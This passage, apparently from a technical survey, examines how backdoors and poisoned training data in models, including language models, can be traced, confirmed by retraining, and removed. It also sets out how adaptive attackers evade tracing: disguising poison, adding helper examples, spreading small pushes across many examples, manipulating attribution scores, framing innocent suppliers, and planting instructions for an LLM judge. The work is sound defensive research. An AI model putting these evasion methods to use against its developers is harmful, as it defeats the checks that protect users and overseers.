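Text matching, which looks for training documents that share words or long runs of words with the query, avoids most of this computation. Each search is quick once a developer has indexed the corpus, and Schoenegger and Roth note that researchers have turned to shared words because this approach can handle datasets of this size. For some backdoors, it would be the best place to start. If the model outputs an unusual web address whenever a certain phrase appears, searching for both may find the poisoned documents in seconds.

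But a document that resembles the output need not have caused it. If a coding assistant recommends a malicious software package, the closest match in the corpus might be a security bulletin that warns against the package by name. Training on the bulletin probably made the recommendation less likely, so removing it would make the problem worse. If the output is a widely copied sentence, the model may have learned it from thousands of pages, and removing the one possible source that a search returns would change nothing.

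The training examples that cause an output can also look nothing like it. A text search, however good its index, cannot find the insecure code that led a model to give harmful advice about ordinary life, or the poisoned text in the *Winter Soldier* experiments.

Schoenegger and Roth saw a milder version of this when they read the nearest neighbours that different methods found in fine-tuning data. Keyword search often matched otherwise unrelated examples because they shared a template, such as a standard instruction to adopt a persona. The gradient and representation methods more often grouped examples by what the answer did. They sometimes put refusals of dangerous requests next to statements about a model's knowledge cutoff, although the subjects are unrelated. The researchers conclude that shared wording alone may be a weak basis for attribution in instruction tuning, which aims to teach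 behaviour more than particular text.

Document retrieval can go beyond exact words by comparing meaning. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier try to find the document that best supports a model's answer. They wrote 3,537 fake encyclopaedia articles so that they would know the correct source of each answer. They also added decoys on the same subjects with the crucial facts removed, because a retrieval system that matches only the subject would rank those just as highly. Across nine open models, the best standard retrieval method put the right article in its top ten 35% of the time. A ranking model they trained for this task, partly on such decoys, raised this to 52%.

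A search that misses the right article almost half the time in a collection of 3,537 would be of limited use in a corpus of hundreds of millions. The task also assumes that the answer expresses knowledge a document can support. That fits a planted falsehood fairly well, but no document supports gibberish or a failure to refuse. With real subjects, many documents may support the same fact, and the model may not have learned it from the one that supports it best.

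Text search could still serve as a first filter that reduces the corpus to a size where gradients take little compute. When Grosse and colleagues computed influence functions for large language models, they used word overlap with the query to narrow down the candidates. But Schoenegger and Roth found that scores from one family of methods were poor at predicting which of two examples another family would rank higher, with the only partial exception being between word overlap and text embeddings. They advise choosing a filter from the same family as the method that follows it. When tracing a backdoor, a keyword filter might therefore discard the documents that a gradient method would have ranked first.

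## Confirming the suspected examples and repairing the model

A ranking of training examples is a hypothesis about which ones caused the bad output. Once a method has narrowed the search to one set of suspected examples, an investigator may be able to test the hypothesis by retraining the model without them.

### Removing the suspects and retraining

The strongest test is to delete the suspected examples, retrain the model in the same way, and measure the attack success rate on the query and on other inputs with the trigger. The investigator should also repeat the training on the complete data, because the backdoor may not appear in every run. Suppose it appears in all three runs on the complete data and in none of three runs without the suspected examples. If the deletion made no difference, this split would have a probability of 1 in 20. With five runs of each kind, the probability would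 be 1 in 252.

The training runs with and without the suspected examples should be otherwise identical. When Luo and colleagues tested deletion on language models, they started every run from the same base model and kept the training data in a fixed order. An investigator can keep the order fixed by setting the suspected examples' weight in the loss to zero, which removes their effect without moving other examples into different batches.

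If the backdoor disappears when the model is retrained without the suspected examples, the list contained enough of the poison that the rest could not implant it. This doesn't show that every example on the list was poisoned, because removing 200 poisoned examples along with 200 clean ones would eliminate the backdoor just as removing the poisoned ones alone would.

If the backdoor survives after the suspected examples are deleted and the model is retrained, the result is harder to interpret, because the examples may be harmless or the list may be incomplete. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, planted 500 images with a small white patch in CIFAR-10, then deleted some of them and retrained. Deleting less than 80% of them brought no improvement. An investigator who had correctly identified 350 of the poisoned images would therefore have seen no effect from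 deleting them, and might have wrongly concluded that all 350 were harmless.

### Choosing what to compare with

Deleting data can also change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the suspects, so the investigator should delete an equal number of random examples as a control and retrain again. Luo and colleagues deleted the fine-tuning examples ranked as contributing most to a model's refusal of harmful requests. The model's score on HarmBench, a test of such refusals, fell from 0.841 to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Without that control, the first drop could have been mistaken for weak evidence that the ranking was correct.

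A random control works best if the random examples resemble the suspects in length, subject and source. But Tailor and colleagues found that deleting the examples that best support an ordinary prediction changes that prediction even when nobody has attacked the data. A random control cannot rule this out, because random examples don't support any particular prediction. An investigator could instead trace a few ordinary outputs with the same method and delete the same number of their top-ranked examples. If those outputs change just as easily, the change in the suspicious output is little evidence of poisoning.

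Shan and colleagues' check on the poison their tracing missed is a good model because the control fitted the question. They wanted to know whether the missed photographs mattered less than other poisoned ones, so they compared them with a random batch of poisoned photographs. A comparison with clean photographs would not have answered that question. The missed photographs did matter much less, but the dataset had only 762 photographs. If 10% were poisoned and the tracing missed 3% of those, the check covered only about two missed photographs, which is weak evidence that missed poison is usually harmless.

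### Adding the suspects to clean data

Deletion tests whether the model needed the suspected examples to learn the behaviour. To test whether they are sufficient to teach it, investigators can add them to clean data and train a new model. If that model has the backdoor and one trained on the clean data alone behaves normally, the suspected examples can produce the backdoor. They may still not have caused it in the original model, because another set of poisoned examples might also have been sufficient. If two suppliers had each planted 500 documents with the same trigger, each supplier's documents would pass this test. Deleting only one supplier's documents would leave the backdoor in place, so testing each set by deletion would implicate neither.

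An investigator can also run the addition test on part of the list, adding only the suspects from one supplier, or only those ranked between 200 and 400, to see whether they produce the behaviour. But a small batch may fail to produce it simply because it has too few examples, so a negative result doesn't show that those examples are harmless.

This test can take much less computation than training from scratch. Souly and colleagues tested their language-switching backdoor by resuming Pythia's training from a checkpoint saved halfway through and running only 100 to 300 more steps. They could do this because Pythia's developers published the code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer state. However, concentrating the suspected examples in a short run may teach the model something it would not have learned from the same examples scattered through a whole corpus, so the investigator also needs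 a control run with equally concentrated random examples. Some backdoors, such as those in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained, become visible only after fine-tuning, so testing for them requires repeating the fine-tuning too.

Checkpoints help less with deletion, because the investigator has to restart from a point before the first suspected example appeared in training. If 250 suspected examples are scattered at random, the first appears on average 0.4% of the way through. Restarting from a checkpoint saves a lot of computation only if the suspected examples arrived late, for example because their supplier delivered data for the last tenth of the run.

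When even one more training run costs too much, the investigator can try unlearning, which changes the trained model directly to remove the influence of the suspected examples. This is the weakest test. Unlearning may remove the behaviour by damaging the model as a whole, so the investigator should also unlearn an equal number of random examples for comparison. If the behaviour remains, the suspected examples may still be responsible, because unlearning often fails even when the investigator has identified exactly the right examples.

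### How much recall a repair needs

To repair a model by deletion and retraining, an investigator has to leave too little poison to implant the backdoor again. Souly and colleagues found 250 documents sufficient for the gibberish backdoor and 100 too few. If an attacker planted 250 and tracing found a share r of them, the number left is

250 × (1 − r).

Fewer than 100 of the 250 poisoned documents remain when recall r is above 60%. At 50% recall, 125 remain, and the outcome is unknown because Souly and colleagues tested no number between 100 and 250.

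The required recall rises with the amount of poison. The table shows the required recall for two targets. The first is to leave fewer than 100 poisoned examples, which would be few enough to prevent the gibberish backdoor. The second is to leave fewer than 20, because Gao and colleagues could poison code-completion models with 20 files.

| Planted examples | Recall that leaves fewer than 100 | Recall that leaves fewer than 20 |
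|---|---|---|
| 250 | above 60% | above 92% |
| 500 | above 80% | above 96% |
| 1,000 | above 90% | above 98% |

The 60% figure holds only for one attack and one way of training, and there is direct evidence that it doesn't apply elsewhere. When Goel and colleagues deleted 80% of their 500 poisoned images, the remaining 100 were still enough for the backdoor to work. They also report similar trends when only 100 images (0.2% of the data) were poisoned, so a few dozen may have been enough there.

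This threshold seems to be particular to backdoors. Goel and colleagues also swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs, so that the model confused them. Retraining worked steadily better as they deleted more of the mislabelled images. The correctly labelled cats and dogs still in the data counteracted the wrong labels, whereas ordinary images never contain a backdoor's trigger and so can't counteract it in the same way.

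Counting missed examples may make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Goel and colleagues deleted a random sample of the poison, whereas a tracing method tends to find the most influential examples first. If the missed examples are mostly weak, as they were in Shan and colleagues' small check, more of them could remain without restoring the backdoor.

An investigator also doesn't know how many examples the attacker planted, so can't calculate recall directly. If a person can recognise the poison on sight, the overlap between two tracing methods' results gives a rough estimate of the total, in the same way that ecologists estimate animal populations. Suppose one method correctly identifies 150 poisoned documents, another identifies 120, and 90 are on both lists. The second method found 60% of the first one's documents (90 of 150). If the methods are independent, it should also have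 found about 60% of all the poison, which gives a total of 200. The two lists together contain 180, so about 20 are missing. But two gradient methods are unlikely to be independent, and if they overlook the same documents, the estimate will be too low.

The poisoned examples already found can help find the rest, for instance if they share an odd phrase. Goel and colleagues doubt that this works in general, citing results from learning theory suggesting that it may be impossible to recognise the others from a small sample if the manipulation is subtle and the data is complex.

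### Unlearning poison that has been found

If unlearning worked, it could avoid the need to retrain a large language model, which can cost millions of dollars. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. Each method had the complete list of poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training. The models were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to judge film reviews. In the main experiments, 1.5% of the data was poisoned.

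No method removed every kind of poison, and none matched retraining overall. The simplest method, further training on the clean data, did well against an attack meant to lower general accuracy, raising the image classifier's accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% after retraining. But it typically failed against targeted attacks. Gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step on the poisoned examples, helped against targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. Against the attack on general accuracy, it left the classifier no more accurate than guessing.

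Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations. Poisoned examples move the model further than the same number of clean ones, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. Poisoned examples also move the model in directions that clean data don't affect. The evidence for both explanations comes from simple regression models, where the researchers could measure the shifts exactly.

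The earlier model with two weights illustrates the second explanation. Clean examples don't affect its trigger weight, so further training on them leaves that weight at −2, whereas retraining without the poison would leave it at 0. Gradient ascent on the poisoned example can change the trigger weight, but it can't start from the exact solution, where the loss on that example and its gradient are both zero. If a small disturbance starts the process, it pushes the output further and further from the attacker's answer, and nothing stops it at the correct one.

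Despite these failures, unlearning works in Shan and colleagues' tracing method because the method only requires the unlearned copy to lose confidence in the attacker's label, and discards the copy afterwards. A repaired model also has to give the right answer and keep its other abilities.

A developer may also wrongly conclude that unlearning succeeded. A common check is a membership test, which is based on the model's loss on an example and is used to infer whether the example was in the training data. Most of the eight unlearning methods did well on this test. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive one. They had added recorded random noise to some training images, and they found that the model's gradients still correlated with that noise after unlearning with every method. For a backdoor with a known trigger, the attack success rate is a more direct measure than either test.

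Later comparisons have not found a reliable method. *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation framework, also gave the methods the full list of poisoned images and found that their effectiveness varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack.

### Unlearning with an incomplete list

One of the eight methods, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), has done better elsewhere. It shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the listed examples than to the rest of the data. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, SSD removed the white-patch backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. Retraining without those images could not remove it, because the other 90% were still in the data.

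This is probably because the backdoor depended on a few parameters. Some were up to 800 times as important to the poisoned images as to other images, so a small sample was enough to locate them. In the experiment with swapped labels, no parameter reached a ratio of 200, and SSD failed completely. SSD also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by about 9 percentage points. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) modified SSD to tolerate outliers better and reduced the average accuracy loss in their tests from 5.68% to 1.41%.

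SSD worked here against a backdoor triggered by a fixed patch in the corner of a photograph, but Pawelczyk and colleagues found that it did not fully remove the subtler poison in their image classifier. Neither group tested a language-model backdoor that responds to the length of a conversation, or to any file path containing a company's name. Such a backdoor might also depend on parameters the model needs for other purposes.

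The investigator also has to choose how strongly to dampen the parameters. Goel and colleagues found this difficult because the setting with the best overall accuracy may leave the backdoor intact. An investigator who knows the trigger can test whether each setting removes the backdoor, but one who has only a list of suspected examples has to rely on indirect signs, such as how many of those examples the model now classifies differently.

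### Rewriting the suspects instead of deleting them

A developer can also correct the suspected examples' answers instead of deleting them, since rewriting examples changed behaviour much more than deleting them or doubling their weight in Luo and colleagues' experiments. In their refusal test, they took examples thought to support refusal and rewrote the answers to encourage compliance, which lowered the HarmBench score from 0.841 to 0.416. Rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 0.631, so the selection mattered, but much of the effect came from the rewriting itself. On another test of harmful requests, rewriting the selected examples was hardly more effective than rewriting random ones.

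That work studied ordinary habits of answering, not poison, but there is reason to expect rewriting to help with backdoors too, because it would supply the clean examples containing the trigger that the data otherwise lack. Suppose the attacker planted 250 documents and tracing found half. If those 125 were deleted, the only remaining examples with the trigger would be the 125 that tracing missed, all with the attacker's answer. If they were rewritten instead, 125 examples with the trigger would have the right answer and 125 the wrong one. A model that can't otherwise tell them apart should then give the attacker's answer about half the time. If tracing found 80% of the poison, this would fall to 20%. In this idealised case, the attack success rate after rewriting equals the share of the poison that tracing missed, so each additional example found lowers it.

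Real models may well tell the examples apart. The correctly answered counterexamples that Wen and colleagues used barely weakened the backdoor that responded to every input above a certain length. Rewriting answers can also overcorrect a model. When Luo and colleagues rewrote answers to encourage refusal, the model resisted more harmful requests, but its score on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 0.516 to 0.252. A developer who corrects poisoned answers also has to know the right answers, which are easier to determine for a mislabelled photograph than for a page of gibberish.

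### Records to keep before an incident

All these tests assume the investigator has the data the model actually trained on. Developers can check this with cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers of web datasets release hashes so users can verify their downloads.

Shan and colleagues point out that an attacker could break into a developer's server after the data are screened but before training begins, so checking the data only at download is not enough. A developer who hashes each document on delivery, after every processing step and again when the training software reads it can later find the step at which an unexplained change occurred. At 32 bytes per hash, one set of hashes for 260 million documents takes up only about 8 gigabytes.

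An intruder who can alter the documents may also be able to alter the list of hashes. To guard against this, the developer can combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until a single hash remains. If the developer gives this final hash to an outsider before training, nobody can later change a document or its hash without creating a mismatch. To prove that one document was in the collection of 260 million, the developer needs to show only 28 other hashes. But a matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since it was hashed, so a document that was already poisoned at that point will still match.

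The provenance record should go back further than the company that delivered the file. Shan and colleagues note that data often pass through several layers of collectors, labellers and brokers. If the record names only the last of these, tracing ends at a broker who may have bought the data from hundreds of people.

Developers can repeat part of the training if they have saved checkpoints, the order of the batches and the random seeds. A checkpoint of a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 156 gigabytes, at 12 bytes per parameter for the weights and the optimizer's state. A hundred checkpoints take up about 16 terabytes, and storing them costs little compared with training the model.

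The same records could let an outside auditor verify which data a model trained on, a procedure called a proof of training data. The auditor repeats the training between two checkpoints on the recorded batches and compares the result with the second checkpoint. This matters if the developer has a motive to hide the responsible documents. But identical computations on different processors can give slightly different results, so the auditor has to accept small discrepancies. Omitting one poisoned document from a stretch of training might change the weights by less than the accepted discrepancy. The proof would then establish that the developer used roughly this dataset, but could still miss the responsible documents.

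### The example, its source and the intention behind it

Retraining can show that a set of documents caused a behaviour, but not whether they entered the data through a weakness in the developer's own systems. Shan and colleagues mention that a successful trace could lead a developer to drop an unreliable data vendor or secure a breached server. The list of poisoned examples could look the same in both cases, and a developer who wrongly drops the vendor leaves the server unsecured.

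An investigator can test a supplier as a whole by retraining the model once without any of that supplier's data and once without an equal amount of data from other suppliers. If only the first removal ends the behaviour, the model needed that supplier's data to learn it. The result does not show who wrote the harmful part, since the supplier may itself be a victim.

Neither test can prove intent. Goel and colleagues note that systematic confusion between two labels can come from an attacker or from annotators who misread their instructions. The training examples could be identical in both cases, and they would then have the same effect on the model. Even the gibberish backdoor could have an innocent cause, such as a faulty website template that printed the same unusual string before a block of garbled characters on 250 pages.

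Some features of the data make an accident less likely. For example, if a rare phrase appears in 250 documents on unrelated sites, always followed by the same malicious link, the pattern is hard to explain unless somebody planted it. But identifying that person requires evidence from outside the training set, such as server logs, account records, payments or messages.

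## How tracing holds up when the attacker expects it

Most of the tracing results so far come from attacks designed only to fool a model or, at most, a data screen. An adaptive attacker, who expects the developer to trace every incident, can also design the poisoned examples to escape the tracing method. A method that works well against ordinary attacks may therefore fail against an adaptive attacker.

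Defences in machine learning have a poor record against attackers who expect them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and Shan and colleagues write that stronger attacks routinely break new defences soon after their release. Attackers can also evade data screens. In 2021 Di Tang and colleagues described a backdoor whose poisoned images produce internal representations much like those of clean images, which removes the difference that spectral signatures and activation clustering rely on.

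Tracing might still deter attackers even if it often fails, because it has to succeed only once to expose them. If an investigator had an independent 50% chance of tracing each of five incidents, the attacker would escape all five about 3% of the time. But incidents with the same model involve the same training data and often the same poison, so a method that fails on the first may well fail on all five.

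### What a fair test requires

In a fair test, the attacker knows the tracing method in detail and adapts the attack to evade it, and the adapted attack still works. Researchers also have to report both the attack success rate and the tracing accuracy, because either figure alone can be misleading.

Suppose an attack works on 95% of triggered inputs and investigators trace 98% of the successes, so the attacker succeeds without being traced on 1.9% of inputs. A disguised version works on only 10% but always escapes tracing. An attacker who fears exposure would choose the disguised version despite its much lower success rate, because it succeeds without being traced about five times as often.

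Researchers should measure tracing accuracy only on attacks that succeeded, because a failed attack leaves no incident to trace. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces a language model's output to passages in its prompt, does this in its adaptive tests. The disguised and undisguised attacks should also use the same amount of poison and computing resources. Somebody other than the method's designers should attempt the attack, because designers have less reason to keep trying until their method breaks.

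### Countermeasures against elimination

Shan and colleagues tested their elimination method, which discards innocent clusters until the poison is left, against an attacker who could read all the training data and knew the model's architecture, its training settings and the details of the tracing method. The attacker could also change every input value by up to 10% and alter the trigger freely. The researchers ran most of the tests on seven of their nine tasks, leaving out the eyeglasses and malware backdoors because their triggers were hard to change.

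They tried four main countermeasures an attacker could use: disguising poisoned examples as clean ones, adding harmless "helper" examples that blur the boundary between the two, splitting the poison into two separate groups, and putting two triggers for the same label into one input. For each of the first three, the table shows the strongest reported version that still let the attack work at least some of the time. Each cell gives the figure before and after the countermeasure.

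| Countermeasure | Attack | Attack success rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise | Trojan, faces | 99.5% → 28.3% | 99.5% → 95.9% | 98.9% → 96.7% |
| Disguise | Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 86.1% → 8.7% | 98.4% → 95.9% | 96.8% → 95.1% |
| 10,000 helper images | Trojan, faces | 99.8% → 21.0% | 99.8% → 94.1% | 99.9% → 98.7% |
| 10 helper images | Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 86.1% → 13.1% | 98.4% → 94.3% | 96.8% → 96.6% |
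| Splitting | Trojan, faces | 99.8% → 97.1% | 99.8% → 97.3% | 99.9% → 96.9% |

Disguises and helper images weakened the attack far more than they weakened the tracing, and the attack stopped working when the researchers pushed either one further. A 28% success rate is still dangerous for a backdoor because the attacker can try the trigger on several inputs. Four independent attempts would succeed at least once 74% of the time. A low success rate is a more serious obstacle for Bullseye Polytope because it targets a single photograph.

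The lower precision with helper images may matter less if the extra false positives are mostly helper images. Those also came from the attacker, so flagging them would not implicate an innocent supplier. The paper doesn't report what share of the false positives were helper images.

Splitting the poison changed little, but of the countermeasures in the table it had the smallest downside for the attacker. The share of poison that tracing missed rose from 0.1% to 3.1%. If the experiment used the full face dataset of 2.6 million images with 10% poisoned, tracing missed about 8,000 images instead of 260. Those images would make up 0.3% of the data, and the white-patch backdoor that Goel and colleagues planted in CIFAR-10 still worked with 0.2% of the data poisoned. The missed images may be the weak ones, as in Shan and colleagues' eyeglasses experiment, but an investigator would have to retrain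 the model to find out.

Combining two triggers had even less effect, and precision and recall stayed above 98.4%. Both triggers led to the same label, so the method grouped the two sets of poison together. When the attacker poisoned half the training data, precision still stayed above 95% and recall above 92%.

The researchers also tested the backdoor that Tang and colleagues designed to evade screens, and report that it lowered precision and recall by less than 4%. They suggest that elimination succeeds because it compares how examples affect the model's parameters, whereas the screens compare representations. This can't be the whole explanation, because elimination uses only the last layer's gradient, (p − u)hᵀ, and the model computes the probabilities p from the representation h. The gradient therefore contains no information that isn't already in h. It may amplify small differences that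 the screens overlook, but elimination still can't distinguish two examples with identical representations.

The paper is inconsistent about some details. It lists four countermeasures in the abstract, five at the start of the tests and six among its contributions, apparently depending on whether it includes Tang and colleagues' backdoor and the larger amounts of poison. It reports that the most effective countermeasure lowered precision and recall by less than 4%, but helper images lowered precision by 5.7 percentage points. It also describes 10,000 helper images as 25% of the training data, which does not fit a dataset of 2.6 million. The starting precision and recall for the disguised face attack are the same as those reported elsewhere for the yellow square on CIFAR-10. The overall pattern is probably right, since it appears in several attacks, but the exact figures need checking.

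### Countermeasures against FIT

Hammoudeh and Lowd name three situations in which FIT, their method for finding both the attacked input and the poison, may fail. There may be too few poisoned examples to stand out, or so many (10% of the data, for example) that they are no longer unusual. The poisoned examples may also influence the attacked input no more than clean ones do. Elimination worked when 10% or more of the data was poisoned, so using both methods would cover the second situation.

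FIT was tested against two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker built an image backdoor from photographs that already had little influence on the target according to GAS, the normalised gradient score that FIT uses. Although this attacker also knew the model's random starting weights, the AUPRC for finding the poison fell by 7%, to 0.93.

In the second test, the attacker designed clean-label images to fool the model and to have low GAS scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose this kind of attack because their method had done worst on it. The AUPRC fell from 0.73 to 0.68 for finding the poisoned images and from 0.86 to 0.78 for finding the attacked photograph. The attacked photograph still ranked near the top, though its average rank slipped from 1.16 to 1.28.

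The attack succeeded 64.3% of the time, compared with 77.9% in the main experiments, but it's unclear how much of the drop came from the disguise. The test needed so much memory that the researchers reduced the number of poisoned images from 50 to 40 and used fewer models to design them. They blame these changes for the drop. Both sets of AUPRC figures come from the reduced setup, so the comparison of tracing accuracy is fair. The attacker also had to approximate GAS, and a better approximation might hide the poison more effectively.

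The results behind these averages also varied widely between attacks. FIT deletes suspicious images and retrains until the attacked photograph no longer gets the attacker's label. When the attacker wanted a frog classified as a deer, FIT stopped after deleting only 17.5% of the poison, or about seven of the 40 images. When the attacker wanted a deer classified as a frog, it deleted 85% of the poison (about 34 images) but also 0.18% of the clean data (about 45 images). Both deletions repaired the model for the attacked photograph, but the first left most of the poison unidentified. More than half the images deleted in the second case were clean, so the deletion would be poor evidence against any one supplier.

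### Does poison have to push towards what it teaches?

Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that hiding from a tracer should weaken an attack. Poisoned examples can change the model's answer only if their gradients align with the target's at some point in training. An attacker might design examples that look harmless when traced using only the finished model, but a method that also uses earlier checkpoints should catch them. The attacker also doesn't know the batch order or the random starting weights, so the examples have to work in most possible training runs. GAS scores every example at every checkpoint, which approximates an average over possible batch orders.

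Part of this argument is simple arithmetic. If L_q(θ_t) is the loss on the query after step t, the total fall in the loss over T steps is

L_q(θ_0) − L_q(θ_T) = Σ_t [L_q(θ_{t−1}) − L_q(θ_t)].

If the attacker's answer was unlikely before training and likely afterward, some training steps must have lowered the loss on that answer. An ideal version of TracIn would attribute each drop to the examples in that step's batch.

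But this limits only the total, and the attacker can spread it over many examples. If the scores of clean examples average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack needs a total push of 1,000, then 50 poisoned examples contribute 20 each, which is easy to notice. With 5,000 examples, each contributes 0.2, which the normal variation hides. If all 5,000 came from one supplier, their total would still be 1,000, whereas the total for 5,000 independent clean examples would vary by only about 70 in either direction. The argument therefore supports tracing poison to a supplier better than tracing it to individual examples, although an attacker could respond by using many suppliers.

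Clean examples can also get the credit for what the poison made possible. Consider a model that turns an input (x₁, x₂) into an internal value h = x₁ + b·x₂ and has two outputs, a·h and h. Both weights, a and b, start at zero. Training happens in two stages:

1. A poisoned example teaches the second output to give 1 on the input (0,1), which moves b to 1.
2. A clean example teaches the first output to give 1 on the input (1,0), which moves a to 1.

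The first output now also gives 1 on the input (0,1), and this is the behaviour the attacker wanted. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient of the query loss with respect to (a, b) is

(ab − 1)·(b, a).

During the first stage, a is zero, so this gradient has no component along b, the only weight that the poisoned example changes. TracIn therefore gives the poisoned example a score of zero and credits the clean example with the whole effect. Retraining without the poisoned example would reveal its role, because b would stay at zero and the model would give 0 on the query. GAS could give the poisoned example some credit at later checkpoints, when a is no longer zero, but it would not rank it above the clean example.

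Something similar may have happened in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained. All the poison was in the pretraining data, but the backdoor emerged later, during clean fine-tuning.

Even when the poison does push the model towards the behaviour, a tracing method has to measure that effect correctly. GAS uses only the saved checkpoints, elimination only the last layer, and RepT only two positions in each example. In the adaptive tests, particular attackers failed to exploit the first two simplifications in classifiers, but other attackers might succeed.

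Experiments on language models better support the half of the argument that says examples which push towards a behaviour can teach it. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Luxi He and colleagues chose 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers. Attacks on a model fine-tuned on these examples succeeded over 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. An investigator needs the converse to hold, so that examples which taught a behaviour visibly push towards it, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Reddy and colleagues' own test on Qwen, an insecure code example ranked below a secure one about 40% of the time, although the insecure code had made the model harmful. This doesn't refute the argument, which concerns the whole of training, because the test used the gradients of the fine-tuned model. But the signal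 was weak even though nobody had tried to hide anything in the dataset, so an adaptive attacker would have little to suppress.

### Adaptive tests on language models

Gao and colleagues ran one of the few adaptive tests of tracing a language model's output to its training data. Their method, CodeTracer, works in three steps:

1. A separate language model reads the bad code completion and writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, called a fingerprint.
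2. A model that compares code by meaning finds the training files with snippets most similar to the malicious code.
3. The separate language model reads each of these files and decides whether it does the same unsafe thing as the fingerprint describes.

The researchers designed two attacks to evade CodeTracer and report that it remained robust against both. Because it compares meaning, renaming variables or rearranging the code should not hide a file. But the method assumes that the poisoned files contain the same unsafe logic as the output. This assumption fails for the constructed text in the *Winter Soldier* experiments and the lists of numbers in subliminal learning, which push the model towards an output without containing the same logic.

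Other adaptive tests cover an easier problem, in which the harmful text is in the model's prompt or in the documents it retrieves. *AttnTrace* finds this text using the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each part of the prompt. The paper reports that the method remained effective against an attacker who tried to keep those weights low for the harmful text, even though the test gave the attacker an advantage by using the weights from only one layer.

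*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents RAGForensics, which uses a language model to judge whether retrieved texts are poisoned. This creates a new weakness, because the attacker writes some of those texts and can include instructions to the judge. RAGForensics still distinguished poisoned from harmless texts accurately when tested against such instructions, and it did well when the attacker mixed correct answers into the poisoned texts. CodeTracer's judge also reads files that an attacker may have written, so tests of it should include attacks on the judge.

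These results are only indirect evidence about tracing to training data. An investigator can remove a retrieved passage and rerun the model in seconds, whereas properly removing a training document means retraining the model. There are also far fewer retrieved passages to check than training documents.

In all of these tests, the designers evaluated their own methods. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published an adaptive test of methods that trace a language model's behaviour to its training data. A useful first test would be to give another group the code for RepT or a gradient method and ask them to build a backdoor that keeps most of its success rate while lowering the method's AUPRC.

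### Attacks that use or manipulate the scores

Attribution could also help attackers. Infusion, a method that Rosser and colleagues published in 2026, uses influence functions to design poisoned data, but according to Luo and colleagues it changes behaviour reliably only in vision models. Designing text with a chosen effect is harder than ranking existing text, but Infusion may also fail in language models because influence estimates often predict poorly how a change to the data will affect them. Investigators who rely on the same estimates would have the same problem.

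People may also try to manipulate attribution scores when money or reputations depend on them. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, raised a data provider's score-based payment to at least 185% of the honest amount in experiments with images and text. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, found that somebody who controls the training of a simple classifier could push up to 94% of chosen examples to the top of an influence ranking. In other tests, such a person could change a measure of fairness by up to 16%.

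Two studies are relevant to tracing, although neither involved hiding a backdoor. Wang and colleagues show that a data supplier can substantially change its attribution scores by altering only its own data. They raised the scores, but an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion would need to lower them while keeping the backdoor, which may be harder. In Yadav and colleagues' experiments, the attacker produced a different model with similar accuracy without changing the data.

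A dishonest developer could use the same approach to make a trace point to examples it wants to blame. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model and the data could compute every score correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. To detect this, the auditor would also have to repeat parts of the training, as in a proof of training data.

### False flags

In a false-flag attack, the attacker makes tracing implicate an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues expect this to be difficult because the attacker would need access to the training data and would have to fool both the model and the tracing method. They didn't test such an attack, and Gao and colleagues exclude false-flag reports.

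Somebody could also skip all of this and simply report an ordinary mistake as the result of poisoning. A tracing method that always returns a ranking would still put some examples at the top, and these might come mostly from one honest supplier. Deleting them might change the model's answer, as in Tailor and colleagues' experiment, so these innocent examples could pass a deletion test. Shan and colleagues' check for incidents without poisoning might catch such a report, but they didn't try it on incidents designed to fool it.

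Hammoudeh and Lowd note that an attacker could also use the repair itself to do damage, by planting examples that cause FIT to delete far too much clean data. They suggest limiting deletions to prevent this.

An investigator can make false flags harder in several ways:

- Run the model on the exact reported input, with the original settings, to confirm that it produces the reported output.
- Add the suspected trigger to new inputs. A real backdoor should work on many of them, while an input designed to fool the model once may have no effect elsewhere. This does not help with poisoning that targets a single input.
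- Retrain the model on all the data with several new random seeds. An attacker who didn't know the original seed had to plant poison that works with most seeds, so the behaviour should usually return. An input tuned to one finished model is less likely to work on the others, although some such inputs do transfer between models.

These checks fail if the attacker plants real poison in an innocent supplier's files. The tracing method then correctly identifies the files, and retraining without them removes the backdoor. Evidence of the supplier's innocence would have to come from elsewhere, such as access logs or an older copy of the files that matches a hash the supplier published before the intrusion.
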